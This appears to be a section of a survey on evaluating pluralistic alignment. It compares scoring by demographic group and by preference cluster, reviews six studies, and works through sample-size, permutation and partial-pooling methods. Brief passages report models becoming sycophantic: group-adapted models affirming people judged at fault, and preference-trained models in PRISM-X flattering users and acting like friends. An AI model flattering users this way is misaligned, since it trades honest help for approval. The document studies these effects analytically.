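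The problem is hard because the groups overlap. If they were separate, a developer could train one lottery for each. But a person can belong to two groups, such as women and people under 30, and receive only one answer, and *K* overlapping groups can create up to 2<sup>*K*</sup> combinations. Brodkey and colleagues propose an algorithm that keeps one lottery per group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups. After each comparison, it updates the lotteries for all of that user's groups.

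With enough comparisons, every group's distortion falls to at most about

$$c = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1}$$

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit on distortion | Guaranteed share of the best lottery's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 48% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 20% |

The guarantee weakens as people choose more reliably, because inconsistent choices carry information about how strongly people prefer one response to another. People who waver between two responses probably value them about equally, but someone who always picks the better one gives no sign of how much better it is.

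The number of groups has little effect on how much data the algorithm needs, because the amount grows only logarithmically with the number of groups. Group size matters more, because a group half as large requires about twice as many comparisons in total for the same precision.

Brodkey and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this limit in the worst case, for instance when a group's label reveals nothing about what its members want. The limit is the same whether or not the groups are useful, so an evaluator can't use it to choose between demographic groups and clusters.

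The guarantee improves if a group's members agree. Let *W* be the group's welfare under its best single lottery, and let *R* be how much higher its welfare would be if every member got their own favorite response. With unlimited data, distortion is then at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - (c-1)\,R/W}$$

as long as the denominator is positive. If everyone in the group has the same favorite, *R* is zero and the limit is 1, however large β is.

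Suppose each person in the invented population values their preferred length at 1 and the other at 0. Members of the same cluster agree completely, so the limit is 1 for both X and Y. For group A, *W* is 0.66 and *R* is 0.34, and for group B they are 0.54 and 0.46. At β = 1, A's limit falls slightly, from 1.08 to 1.04, and B's hardly changes. At β = 4, the new formula does not improve on the old limit of 2.07 for either group.

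Two of the assumptions behind this result are harder to meet for clusters, which the result seems to favor. The developer has to form the clusters before training, and the chatbot needs data that identifies a new user's cluster, such as earlier ratings or saved settings. Members of a cluster also have to agree about the responses to the prompt in question, which their agreement on past ratings doesn't ensure.

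A low distortion is a guarantee only for the groups that the developer named. If those groups are A and B, the always-long chatbot has a distortion of 1 for both, the best possible, since no single lottery would satisfy more of either group. But it satisfies no one in Y, so Y's distortion would be infinite. Because groups may overlap, a developer who knew everyone's cluster could name A, B, X and Y, and the guarantee would cover all four.

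Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they turned into one simulated comparison per person. They scored six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The algorithm's worst-group distortion, where lower is better, was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a standard method that learned one lottery for everyone and 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. The standard method produced higher average welfare than random choice but lower welfare for several groups, so it ranked above random choice on the average and below it on the worst-group score.

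The evaluation used held-out people, which avoids one kind of circularity, but the algorithm had been conditioned on the same six groups used to score it, while its rivals had no group information. The main results also assume that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. This means β is infinite, a case for which the theory provides no guarantee. With β = 4, the algorithm still had the lower worst-group distortion, 1.09 compared with 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues did not score clusters of people with similar taste in coffee, so they could have missed a group like Y.

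## What published comparisons of methods show under each unit

Most of the raters and chatbots in those reversals were invented. To show a reversal with real methods, a study would have to score the same methods on the same people's ratings twice, once by demographic group and once by cluster. None of the six studies compared here does that in its main results. In the judgments below, we can therefore only infer from each study's design whether a method that wins under one unit would also win under the other.

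Three of the studies score countries or demographic groups. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicts how whole populations answer survey questions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* adapts models to 13 demographic groups and compares each model with its own group. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trains one model for everyone and breaks its score down by demographics.

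Two more studies use demographics to choose the training data but do not score any group separately. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, train separate models on feedback from different social groups. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, train on a demographically representative panel. Both studies use an AI judge to score the results. Only Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ask people to judge models adapted to them personally.

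| Study | Methods compared | Who gets a score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | several imagined opinions per demographic group; models of broad communities | countries, some demographic groups | 8–26% less error |
| *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* | preference training; ordinary fine-tuning; a label in the prompt | 13 demographic groups | preference training gains more than fine-tuning in 83% of pairs |
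| Imai and colleagues | variable or fixed preference strength | demographic groups, conversation types | variable strength has the higher average across groups |
| Ali and colleagues | training on feedback from contrasting groups | no group (AI judge) | differences of 3–5 percentage points |
| Sana and colleagues | training on a representative panel or on all of PRISM | no group (AI judge) | the panel's model wins 61.8% of the time |
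| Kirk and colleagues | personal training; pooled training; personal prompts; no extra training | 530 individuals, averaged | personal training beats no extra training by 5.8 points and pooled training by 1.5 |

### Predicting a country's answers

The method in *Demographic Pluralism* estimates what share of a country's population would choose each answer to a survey question, without training on anyone's survey answers. For each question, a language model decides whether education, religion and ethnicity matter in addition to age and gender. The method combines the relevant categories into groups and drops implausible ones, leaving an average of about 32 groups. A language model then writes one to three short opinions that members of each group might hold, for a total of about 88 per question and country. Another model answers the question from each point of view, and the method averages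 the answers.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 question-country pairs, measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and real answers, where a lower distance means a closer match. With Qwen2.5 7B, the method they tested had a distance of 0.268, compared with 0.391 for asking the model to answer as someone from that country and 0.355 for Modular Pluralism, which averages the answers of models trained on text from different communities.

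The new demographic method didn't do best in every comparison. Fine-tuning Mistral 7B on real survey answers, without demographic groups, gave a distance of 0.217 on new questions, compared with 0.292 for the demographic method (lower is better). With Qwen2.5, the same kind of fine-tuning did far worse, with a distance of 0.539 compared with 0.270 for the demographic method.

They also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered:

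| Version | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |
| No demographic groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
| One opinion per group | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |

Including demographic groups improves results for all four models, but allowing only one opinion per group worsens them more than removing the groups does. With Qwen3, removing the groups raises the distance by about 0.04, while allowing one opinion per group raises it by 0.12. This supports the view that a demographic group's average hides important disagreement, though part of the increase may occur simply because one opinion per group leaves far fewer opinions to average. Mistral was an exception on a subset of questions about health and the environment, where it did best with one opinion per group.

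The groups may be useful partly because they make the model produce varied opinions. Counting every group equally gave slightly better overall results than weighting groups by their share of the population. If the predictions for each group were accurate, the correct population weights should do best. Wu and colleagues found larger errors for groups with more weight, which helps explain the result. Their weights are also approximate, because they multiply each category's share as if religion and ethnicity, for example, were unrelated.

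To check that errors weren't canceling out within countries, the study used individual survey records to work out the actual answers of many of the demographic groups. The distance from those answers was 0.381 with one opinion per group and 0.267 with several. This is good evidence that using several opinions improves predictions for the groups themselves. But the check compared only those two versions, so it doesn't establish that the full method predicts a group's answers better than a method without groups.

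Researchers could use the same survey records to cluster respondents by their answers to other questions. Using several opinions would probably still work better than using one, because people in the same demographic group can belong to different clusters and a single opinion can't represent them all. Using demographic groups is less likely to keep its advantage, because an imagined opinion of a young Christian woman needn't match any cluster of real respondents.

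### Adapting a model to one group

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* defines success more narrowly. A model gets a point if its preferred answer to a survey question is the most common answer in its target group. The 13 groups are based on political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status. For training, the researchers paired a reply supporting the group's most common answer with a reply supporting another answer. In 83% of 52 comparisons, direct preference optimization, which trains on both replies, improved the match more than ordinary fine-tuning on only the first reply.

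A model could improve its score just by learning which answers are popular with everyone. The study therefore looked at held-out questions on which the groups' most common answers differed:

| Method | Chose its own group's answer | Chose another group's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Group's label in the prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% |
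| Direct preference optimization | 40.6% | 28.0% |

The models learned something specific about their groups from thousands of training examples, but very little from a demographic label in the prompt. The difference was largest for political groups, which fits the earlier evidence that politics predicts survey answers far better than gender does.

Direct preference optimization improved the match for every group but widened the gap between the best- and worst-served groups for all five characteristics, though for education and income the widening could be due to chance. The untrained models matched men better than women, but women gained about three times as much and ended up ahead. Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more. An evaluator would therefore call the training a success based on the worst-group score but see a problem in the inequality between groups.

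The sycophancy results also depend on the scoring rule. The researchers gave the models posts by people whom an online community had judged to be at fault in a personal conflict. Models adapted to Democrats generally affirmed the posters more than before adaptation, and models adapted to Republicans affirmed them less. Ordinary fine-tuning made models hedge much less, by more than one point on a five-point scale, while direct preference optimization changed their style only slightly. Fine-tuning therefore scores better if less hedging and less affirmation count as improvements, but direct preference optimization scores better if any side effect counts against a method.

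Scoring by cluster would probably make these adapted models look worse. Suppose 55% of a group chooses answer A and 45% chooses B. Training rewards A and penalizes B, so a model that always answers A gets a full score for representing the group. The same model would score zero on a cluster made up of the 45%. The researchers say their score doesn't measure disagreement within groups. They also suggest repeating the training with randomly formed groups, which would help separate the effect of a demographic label from the effect of training on any set of opinions.

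### Training without group labels, scoring with them

*MixDPO* changes how training treats the strength of a preference. Let *d* be the difference in reward between two replies. Direct preference optimization assumes that a rater prefers the first reply with probability σ(β*d*), where β again measures how reliably people choose the higher-reward reply and is the same for every comparison. Imai and colleagues let β vary and average over its possible values:

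$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\sigma(\beta d)\right]$$

If *d* is 1 and β is always 2, the probability is 88%. If β is 0.5 for half the comparisons and 3.5 for the other half, its average is still 2, but the probability falls to 80%. The model learns the distribution of β from the comparisons, without using demographic data.

The evaluation does use demographics. Its main measure is the preference margin, the difference between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the reply a rater preferred and the one they rejected. With ordinary direct preference optimization, small education groups tended to have below-average margins on both PRISM and Community Alignment. On PRISM, letting β vary raised the average margin when every group counted equally, but left it about the same when every comparison counted equally.

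This is weak evidence that the method serves small groups better. Margins can grow without the model predicting more choices correctly. For example, doubling every margin doubles the average but doesn't change which replies the model prefers. The researchers also sampled only 425 test examples per dataset, so small groups may contribute very few. The share of each group's choices that the model predicts correctly would be easier to interpret.

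The method's design also gives reason to doubt that the advantage would hold when scoring by preference cluster. Both distributions that Imai and colleagues use allow only positive values of β, so raters can differ in how strongly they prefer a reply but not in which reply they prefer. If one cluster wants long answers and another wants short ones, the method cannot represent both. It might still help if clusters differ only in how consistently their members choose.

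### Training on one group's feedback

Ali and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then trained pairs of models on equal amounts of feedback, with one model in each pair for each group: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated this with seven base models and used GPT-4o-mini to score the outputs.

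Models trained on women's feedback were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Training on liberal instead of conservative feedback raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white instead of Black participants' feedback raised it by 4.6 points.

GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on feedback from the more generous raters. Black participants had rated the same responses an estimated 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did, and conservatives had rated them about 28% higher than liberals did. Generous ratings may give a model fewer examples of what to avoid. Alternatively, the groups may define emotional awareness differently, and GPT-4o-mini's scores may fit the definition of white and liberal participants better. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't establish agreement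 with Black or conservative participants. These results don't show that any group's feedback is better, or that any group would prefer its own model.

If members of each group scored the outputs, the rankings could reverse, with each group preferring the model trained on its own feedback. Differences between clusters could be larger than those between demographic groups. Chance-corrected agreement about toxicity within the six demographic groups was only 0.33 to 0.44, so each group contained people who judged toxicity quite differently. Training on the strictest and most lenient raters would separate those people more sharply, but it would show differences in strictness, not necessarily in values.

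Ali and colleagues found that how they combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Compared with an untrained model, toxicity fell by 0.242 when they trained on every rating and by 0.158 when they trained on the majority's verdict. This 0.084 difference is more than twice the 0.035 difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. They attribute the result to preserving disagreement, but training on each response's average rating, which also discards disagreement, reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as training on every rating. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping information about how toxic people found a response.

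### Training on a representative panel

Sana and colleagues used sortition, a procedure from citizens' assemblies that selects people at random while meeting demographic quotas. They drew a panel of 145 PRISM participants to match US adults on seven characteristics, including ethnicity, religion and education. The selection rule makes the lowest chance any person has of being selected as high as possible, which keeps people with rare combinations of characteristics from almost always being left out.

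One study compared several ways of training Llama models on PRISM. One method used only the comparisons made by a selected panel. Another used everyone's comparisons but weighted each person by their chance of being selected for the panel. A third used PRISM's own representative American sample, and a fourth used all participants without weights.

The scoring used 75 rules for AI behavior that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier study. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the panel's version beat the version trained on all participants in 61.8% of rankings and the version trained on the American sample in 57.6%. The weighted version beat the unweighted one in only 52.0%.

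The researchers attribute the improvement to demographic representation, but their own mathematics gives a reason for doubt. Let π<sub>*i*</sub> be person *i*'s chance of selection and *L<sub>i</sub>* the average training loss on that person's comparisons. Averaged over all the panels that the procedure could draw, the panel's training loss is

$$\frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$$

which is exactly the loss that the weighted version minimizes. If representation were the main cause, the weighted version should gain roughly as much as the panel. It gained far less: 2 percentage points above an even result, compared with nearly 12 for the panel.

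The amount of repetition is an alternative explanation. All the models trained for the same number of steps, but on datasets of very different sizes:

| Training data | Comparisons | Average uses of each comparison | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's American sample | 9,541 | about 12 | 2 |
| Everyone, weighted | 57,750 | about 2 | 3 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 57,750 | about 2 | 4 |

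The more often a model saw each comparison, the higher it ranked. Sana and colleagues partly addressed this by shortening training on the two small datasets until those models had changed by about as much as the others. The ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank modestly, so repetition is less likely to explain the whole effect, but equalizing repetition would require cutting the panel's training to about a tenth. A random panel of 145 people with no quotas would be a better control, but it isn't among the main conditions. Sana and colleagues also trained on only one draw of the panel, so the results may depend on its particular members.

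Even if representation did cause the improvement, the study doesn't establish that any demographic group is better served. The rules reflect what Americans could broadly agree on, so someone whose preferred rules lost the vote has no influence on the score. The improvement could therefore remain, disappear or reverse if it were measured by demographic group or by learned preference cluster. The earlier PRISM experiment is more informative here because it had panels choose among chatbots and measured each population's satisfaction separately, although it compared existing chatbots and not training methods.

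### Asking the same people two years later

*PRISM-X* is the strongest test of personal adaptation among the six because the people who supplied the training data returned to judge the results. In September 2025, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries each held up to four conversations with four models at once, without knowing which model was which.

The untuned model was Llama 3.1 8B with its standard training. A pooled model had extra training on everyone's PRISM preferences. A personal model had similar training but also learned a short numerical description of each participant, which it used when talking to that person. The remaining model received personal information in its prompt: either demographics alone, or demographics together with GPT-4o's summary of the participant's past conversations, ratings and self-description. (Half of these prompted models used a larger version of Llama.)

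| Model | Favorite after the opening reply | Rating out of 100, relative to the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | – |
| Personal information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on human preferences in general. People rated the personal model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, but its advantage in the final rankings wasn't statistically significant. This fits the finding that personal differences added almost nothing to predictions of PRISM choices. The personal model's small advantage may also come partly from the two models' different training objectives. Giving people the personal model with a stranger's numerical description in place of their own would test this directly.

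Demographics were a poor basis for adaptation. Models prompted with demographics alone averaged a rating of 52, compared with 59 when the summary was added and 65 for the personal model. The seven-point gap between the prompting conditions is large next to standard errors of less than one point, though Kirk and colleagues describe the differences between these conditions as minimal. The untuned model averaged about 59, so demographics alone lowered ratings, and demographics with the summary brought no visible benefit.

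Reply length explains part of this. Prompted models wrote the shortest opening replies, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 355 for the two models with extra training. Each additional 100 characters multiplied a reply's odds of being the favorite by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the prompted models' disadvantage was no longer significant, but the personal model still had a significant advantage. The researchers also caution that prompting would probably work better with more capable models.

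Models with extra training would probably still outperform the untuned model when scored by demographic group, at least for large groups. The personal model's 5.8-point lead over the untuned model has a standard error of about 0.7 points. In a group containing a tenth of the participants, the standard error would be roughly 2.1 points, so a 5.8-point lead would still be detectable. The personal model's 1.5-point lead over the pooled model would be too small to distinguish from noise.

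Scoring by preference cluster is more likely to change the result of the comparison. An AI judge scored the models as more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend after the extra training, and participants on average rewarded both traits. A cluster of people who dislike flattery might prefer the untuned model, and scores by demographic group could hide that preference.

### Groups that experimenters built

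Most early preference datasets didn't identify who gave each rating, so researchers testing earlier methods for pluralistic alignment usually had to construct groups or simulate people. Wu and colleagues note that MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method for learning from conflicting preferences, needs training data curated separately for each community. Variational preference learning, also from 2024, tries to avoid this requirement by inferring a hidden description of each user from their choices. Kirk and colleagues list it among the methods typically tested on users simulated by a language model.

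Several experiments described earlier also used data with built-in differences for the methods to find, including the artificial personalities in the EM-DPO study and the synthetic users of Barreto and colleagues. These tests can show whether a method works when distinct groups exist, but not whether real people form such groups. Eldagla and colleagues, for example, easily detected the camps they had planted in PRISM but found nothing comparable in the real data.

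Experiments with artificial users also can't settle the choice of unit, because the experimenter decides what a group label means. If every artificial user labeled "expert" wants detailed answers and every "novice" wants simple ones, the declared groups and the preference clusters are identical, so either unit gives the same score and the same winning method. With real people, the two units divide the population differently, and built-in groups remove that difference.

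Simulating individuals instead of whole groups isn't a reliable substitute for asking real people either. *PRISM-X* repeated its experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's demographics, values and description of how an AI should behave. The simulated participants' average preferences for the four models closely matched the real ones, but their individual choices did not:

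| Judge | Picked the participant's actual favorite |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after holding its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings | 68.8% |

The simulated participants who read the real conversations also ranked the pooled model slightly ahead of the personal one, while people ranked them the other way round. Both differences are small, but the test of whether personalization works is which model ranks higher, so a researcher using only that simulation would have concluded that it didn't work.

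The order in which models were listed also affected the simulated participants' rankings. When these participants held their own conversations, they ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%, although the order was random. Real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. The simulated participants' conversations were also much more alike than those of real people. Clusters formed from the simulated rankings could therefore reflect the order of the models, and comparisons between demographic groups could reflect assumptions in GPT-4o about those groups.

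### The comparison that is missing

The cluster-based studies described earlier didn't score competing methods against both demographic groups and clusters. Mohammadi and colleagues scored their sexism models only against clusters, and Sorensen and colleagues compared clusters with demographics only as information for predicting ratings.

The *PRISM-X* data could support such a comparison. They link each participant's 2025 ratings of the four models to their demographics and 2023 ratings, so a researcher could form clusters from the 2023 ratings, then use the 2025 ratings to score all four models by demographic group and by cluster. The personal model would have an unfair advantage because it was trained on the 2023 ratings used to form the clusters. Comparing the pooled model with the untuned one would be fairer, although the pooled model was also trained on those ratings, without information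 about who gave them.

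## How an evaluation can report both units

An evaluator who has rater-linked data can score the same methods by demographic group and by preference cluster. If the two rankings of the methods disagree, someone has to decide which ranking fits the evaluation's purpose.

### Matching the unit to the purpose

Declared demographic groups suit an audit of unequal treatment. If a chatbot misunderstands a dialect, the people it fails share that dialect but may have very different tastes, so preference clustering would put them in different groups. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic attributes most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and warn against assuming that each group has one characteristic viewpoint. Supporters of clusters would object that a chatbot can pass the audit while ignoring everyone who wants short answers, as the chatbot that always gave long answers nearly did.

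Clusters are a good unit for testing whether a system serves people whose preferences conflict. Supporters of demographic groups would object that clusters can only reflect disagreements that appeared in the ratings used to form them, and that no organization can contest a score on a cluster's behalf. Their objection is strongest for choices between ordinary chatbot replies. Researchers have yet to find reliable clusters for these choices, so cluster scores for them are best treated as exploratory.

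To test a claim that a chatbot adapts to each user, the evaluator should check whether people prefer their own version to the pooled one, as *PRISM-X* did. But an average over individuals can hide that those who lose out share a background or a taste, so people who favor evaluating by demographic group or preference cluster would ask for a breakdown. Those who prefer individual scores would object that the breakdown averages over people who disagree. Reporting the spread of scores within each group partly addresses this objection.

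An evaluation with one narrow purpose can report results mainly by demographic group or by learned preference cluster and use the other unit as a check. An evaluation meant to support a general claim that a model serves people who disagree needs results for both.

### A procedure for scoring both

1. Before looking at any results, write down the claim, the demographic partition, the number of clusters, the clustering method and the main comparison.
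2. Divide the items at random into a fitting set and a scoring set, and keep both out of the methods' training data. In DICES-350, each set would contain 175 conversations judged by the same 104 raters. In a dataset like PRISM, where people write their own prompts, divide each person's conversations instead.
3. Form the clusters from the fitting set alone, check that they are stable, and freeze everyone's membership.
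4. Score every method on the scoring set for everyone together, for each demographic group, for each cluster, and for each combination of group and cluster.
5. Repeat the scoring on random partitions with the same group sizes.
6. Use partial pooling to steady the scores of small combinations, and publish the raw scores and numbers of raters beside them.
7. Compare the rankings. If the same method leads under both units by more than chance would explain, the choice of unit doesn't affect the conclusion. If the leader changes, publish both rankings and let the claim from the first step determine which one comes first.

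Reporting results for each combination of demographic group and preference cluster helps to locate a failure. In the invented population of 100 raters, the always-long chatbot fails cluster Y in both demographic groups, so its failure depends on raters' preferences. The uneven chatbot serves group B worse in both clusters, so its failure depends on demographic group.

### How many raters it takes

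Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gap of five percentage points between two groups' satisfaction rates when both are near 50%. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of independent judgments needed from each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570$$

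The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power.

Ratings from one person aren't independent, because some people are easier to please than others. If each rater gives *m* ratings and any two ratings from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the evaluator needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many judgments as if all the ratings were independent. With 20 ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator needs 2.9 times as many.

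| Ratings per rater | Ratings needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 1,570 |
| 5 | about 2,200 | about 440 |
| 20 | about 4,550 | about 230 |
| 100 | about 17,100 | about 170 |

Extra ratings from the same people help less and less. Even with unlimited ratings from each person, the study would need 157 raters per group (0.1 × 1,570).

PRISM's British and American samples have about 300 people each. Kirk and colleagues chose that size because it was the smallest for which they could get a statistical guarantee of representativeness, which is a different goal from comparing groups. With 150 men and 150 women, such a sample would fall just short of 80% power to detect a five-point gap, however many replies each person rated. If each person rated the same chatbot 20 times, the sample could detect a gap of about 6 points. For a group that makes up a tenth of the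 sample, the smallest detectable gap is about 10 points.

PRISM is less sensitive than this, because a typical participant rated a given chatbot's opening reply only about once. If ratings are reduced to "satisfied" or "not satisfied", only a gap of about 15 points or more between men and women would be reliably detectable.

The correlation of 0.1 may also be too low. Homan and colleagues' estimates of how much raters differ in DICES imply a correlation of about 0.18 between one person's yes-or-no safety verdicts on different conversations, if about half the verdicts are "yes". With that correlation and 20 ratings per person, the study would need about 350 raters per group. Safety verdicts depend heavily on how strict the rater is, so the correlation for satisfaction with a chatbot could be lower.

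Other research favors recruiting more people over asking each person for more ratings. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) simulated studies with 100 documents and three judgments per summary, and found that statistical power dropped sharply when only a few raters supplied all the judgments. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many raters should judge each DICES conversation. For one common measure of error, the best number was 40 when the analysis left out how raters behaved across conversations and 100 when it included this. Homan and colleagues recommend that a team with a limited budget recruit more raters per item and give each rater fewer items.

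Comparing two methods takes many ratings even when raters aren't split into groups. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found in simulations that a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, to separate two models by their average error. Few test sets have that many. DICES-350 has 36,400 ratings, but only about 7,300 on average from each of its five ethnic groups.

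A change in ranking between groups is even harder to detect. An evaluator needs about 3,140 independent judgments of each chatbot from each group to establish that one chatbot's lead over another is five points larger in group A than in group B. This is twice as many as before, because four averages contribute error instead of two. Having the same people rate both chatbots offsets some of this increase, because each rater's general strictness cancels out.

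Small clusters are harder to enlarge than small demographic groups. An evaluator can use quotas to recruit more people from a demographic group, but can't tell who belongs to a cluster until they have rated something. The cluster that judged sexism most strictly, for instance, had 49 of 348 raters. Detecting a five-point gap between a cluster with that share of raters and everyone else would take about 940 raters in total at 20 ratings each, compared with about 460 for two groups of equal size.

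### Random partitions of the same sizes

Every partition has a worst-served group, so an evaluator needs to know how low the worst score would fall by chance. The evaluator shuffles the group labels among the raters, recomputes the scores, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Each rater keeps their own ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues use shuffling because common significance tests assume that ratings are independent, but ratings of the same item or by the same person are related. The group sizes also have to stay the same, because small groups have more variable scores. Orlikowski and colleagues kept them roughly the same in their random control.

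Suppose 400 people in four equal groups each rate a chatbot once, and 60% of them are satisfied. A worst-group score of 54% would be weak evidence of unequal service, because more than a third of random partitions would have a worst score at least that low. Only about 1% would have a worst score of 48% or lower. Comparing the real worst score with those from random partitions also accounts for the tendency of the worst score to fall by chance as the number of groups grows.

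A variant tests whether demographic groups matter once the clusters are known. The evaluator shuffles the demographic labels only among members of the same cluster. If the real gap between demographic groups is still larger than nearly all the shuffled gaps, differences between the clusters can't explain it.

The evaluator should also compare the clusters with groups based only on how strictly people rate, because clusters that differ only in strictness will easily outperform random ones. To form these groups, the evaluator can sort raters by their average rating in the fitting set and split the list into groups of the same sizes as the clusters. If these groups show the same gaps between methods, the clusters add nothing beyond what raters' average strictness already shows.

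An evaluation that tests several groups, clusters and combinations also needs to correct for multiple tests. Prabhakaran and colleagues report results both without a correction and with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings declared significant. Reporting both is sensible for exploring many combinations, but the main comparison, named in advance, should be judged by the corrected result.

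### Partial pooling for small combinations

Crossing the units quickly produces tiny cells. Five ethnic groups and four clusters make 20 combinations, so the 104 raters of DICES-350 would average about five per combination. Partial pooling steadies the score of a small cell by moving it toward a reference value, such as the overall average:

$$\text{pooled score} = w \times \text{cell's own score} + (1 - w) \times \text{reference}, \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

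Raj applied the same weighting to individual participants. Here, τ² is the variance of the true scores across cells, and *V* is the sampling variance of the cell's score. A cell with more raters has a smaller *V*, so its own score gets more weight.

Suppose the overall satisfaction rate is 60%, the true cell scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and three cells of different sizes all score 48%. Each rater again gives 20 ratings with a correlation of 0.1:

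| Raters in the cell | Weight on the cell's own score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 | 56.8% |
| 20 | 0.59 | 52.9% |
| 200 | 0.93 | 48.8% |

The evaluator has to estimate τ² from the data, by taking the observed variance between cells and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce. With only a few cells this estimate is rough, so it is worth checking whether the conclusions hold for a larger or smaller value.

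The choice of reference matters even more for small cells. The evaluator can replace the overall average with a prediction based on the cell's demographic group and cluster. If the group scores 4 points below average and the cluster 6 points below, the reference is 50%. With the same weight, the five-person cell's pooled score is then 49.5% instead of 56.8%. Wu and Bodhwani accept partial pooling for sparse groups if researchers state such assumptions.

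Partial pooling can make an audit understate a chatbot's failure on a small group, because it moves that group's score toward everyone else's. DICES, for example, has only ten Indigenous raters. A reassuring pooled score for a group that small is weak evidence of equal treatment, and the remedy is to recruit more raters from that group.

An estimate of "no difference" can also result from too little data. In one model by Homan and colleagues, the additional effect of being both East Asian and in the "other" education category has an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no effect. But the plausible range runs from 0.04 to 24, so we can learn almost nothing about that combination from the data. Scores for small cells should therefore be published with their ranges.

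### A proposed disclosure standard

*Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes that research on pluralistic alignment disclose more about subgroups. It argues that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, no number of pooled comparisons can determine both the make-up of the subgroups and what each one prefers.

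The paper illustrates this with simulated people in two subgroups who have opposite preferences about five attributes. A single model fitted to everyone's comparisons learned weights close to zero, so it predicted that people would choose about evenly between any two responses. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the pooled preferences, which is a typical error of about 9 percentage points, but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups, which is about 25 points.

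If 75% of one group and 25% of an equally large group prefer response A, a model that predicts 50% has no pooled error, but its squared error for each group is 0.25² = 0.0625.

The simulation also varied how much the subgroups differed. The error within subgroups was 1.08 times the pooled error when the difference was smallest and 4.32 times when it was largest. This ratio can mislead because it also rises when the pooled error shrinks. In the simple case it would be infinite, although the model is wrong by only 25 points. The error within each subgroup is more informative than the ratio.

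The argument, like the impossibility proof by Chidambaram and colleagues, is weaker for datasets that link several choices to the same person. The simulation had opposing subgroups built in, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

The position paper asks researchers to disclose four things:

- the composition of the subgroups;
- the estimated preferences within each subgroup, with their uncertainty;
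- the size of the identification gap, meaning how much the pooled data leave undetermined about the subgroups;
- how far the conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of subgroups.

These items would reveal when a model matches the whole population but reverses two groups' preferences, provided the researchers disclosed those two groups. They would also make it harder to claim success for a minority from a pooled score. Researchers whose data have neither group labels nor rater IDs would have to admit that they can't estimate subgroup preferences without strong assumptions.

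The standard would not stop a developer from disclosing the wrong subgroups. The developer of the always-long chatbot could satisfy the second item by reporting on groups A and B without mentioning cluster Y. The fourth item would reveal this only if the developer also tried other ways of dividing people, not just other sizes for the same groups. The four items also allow a developer to use the same ratings to form clusters and to score them.

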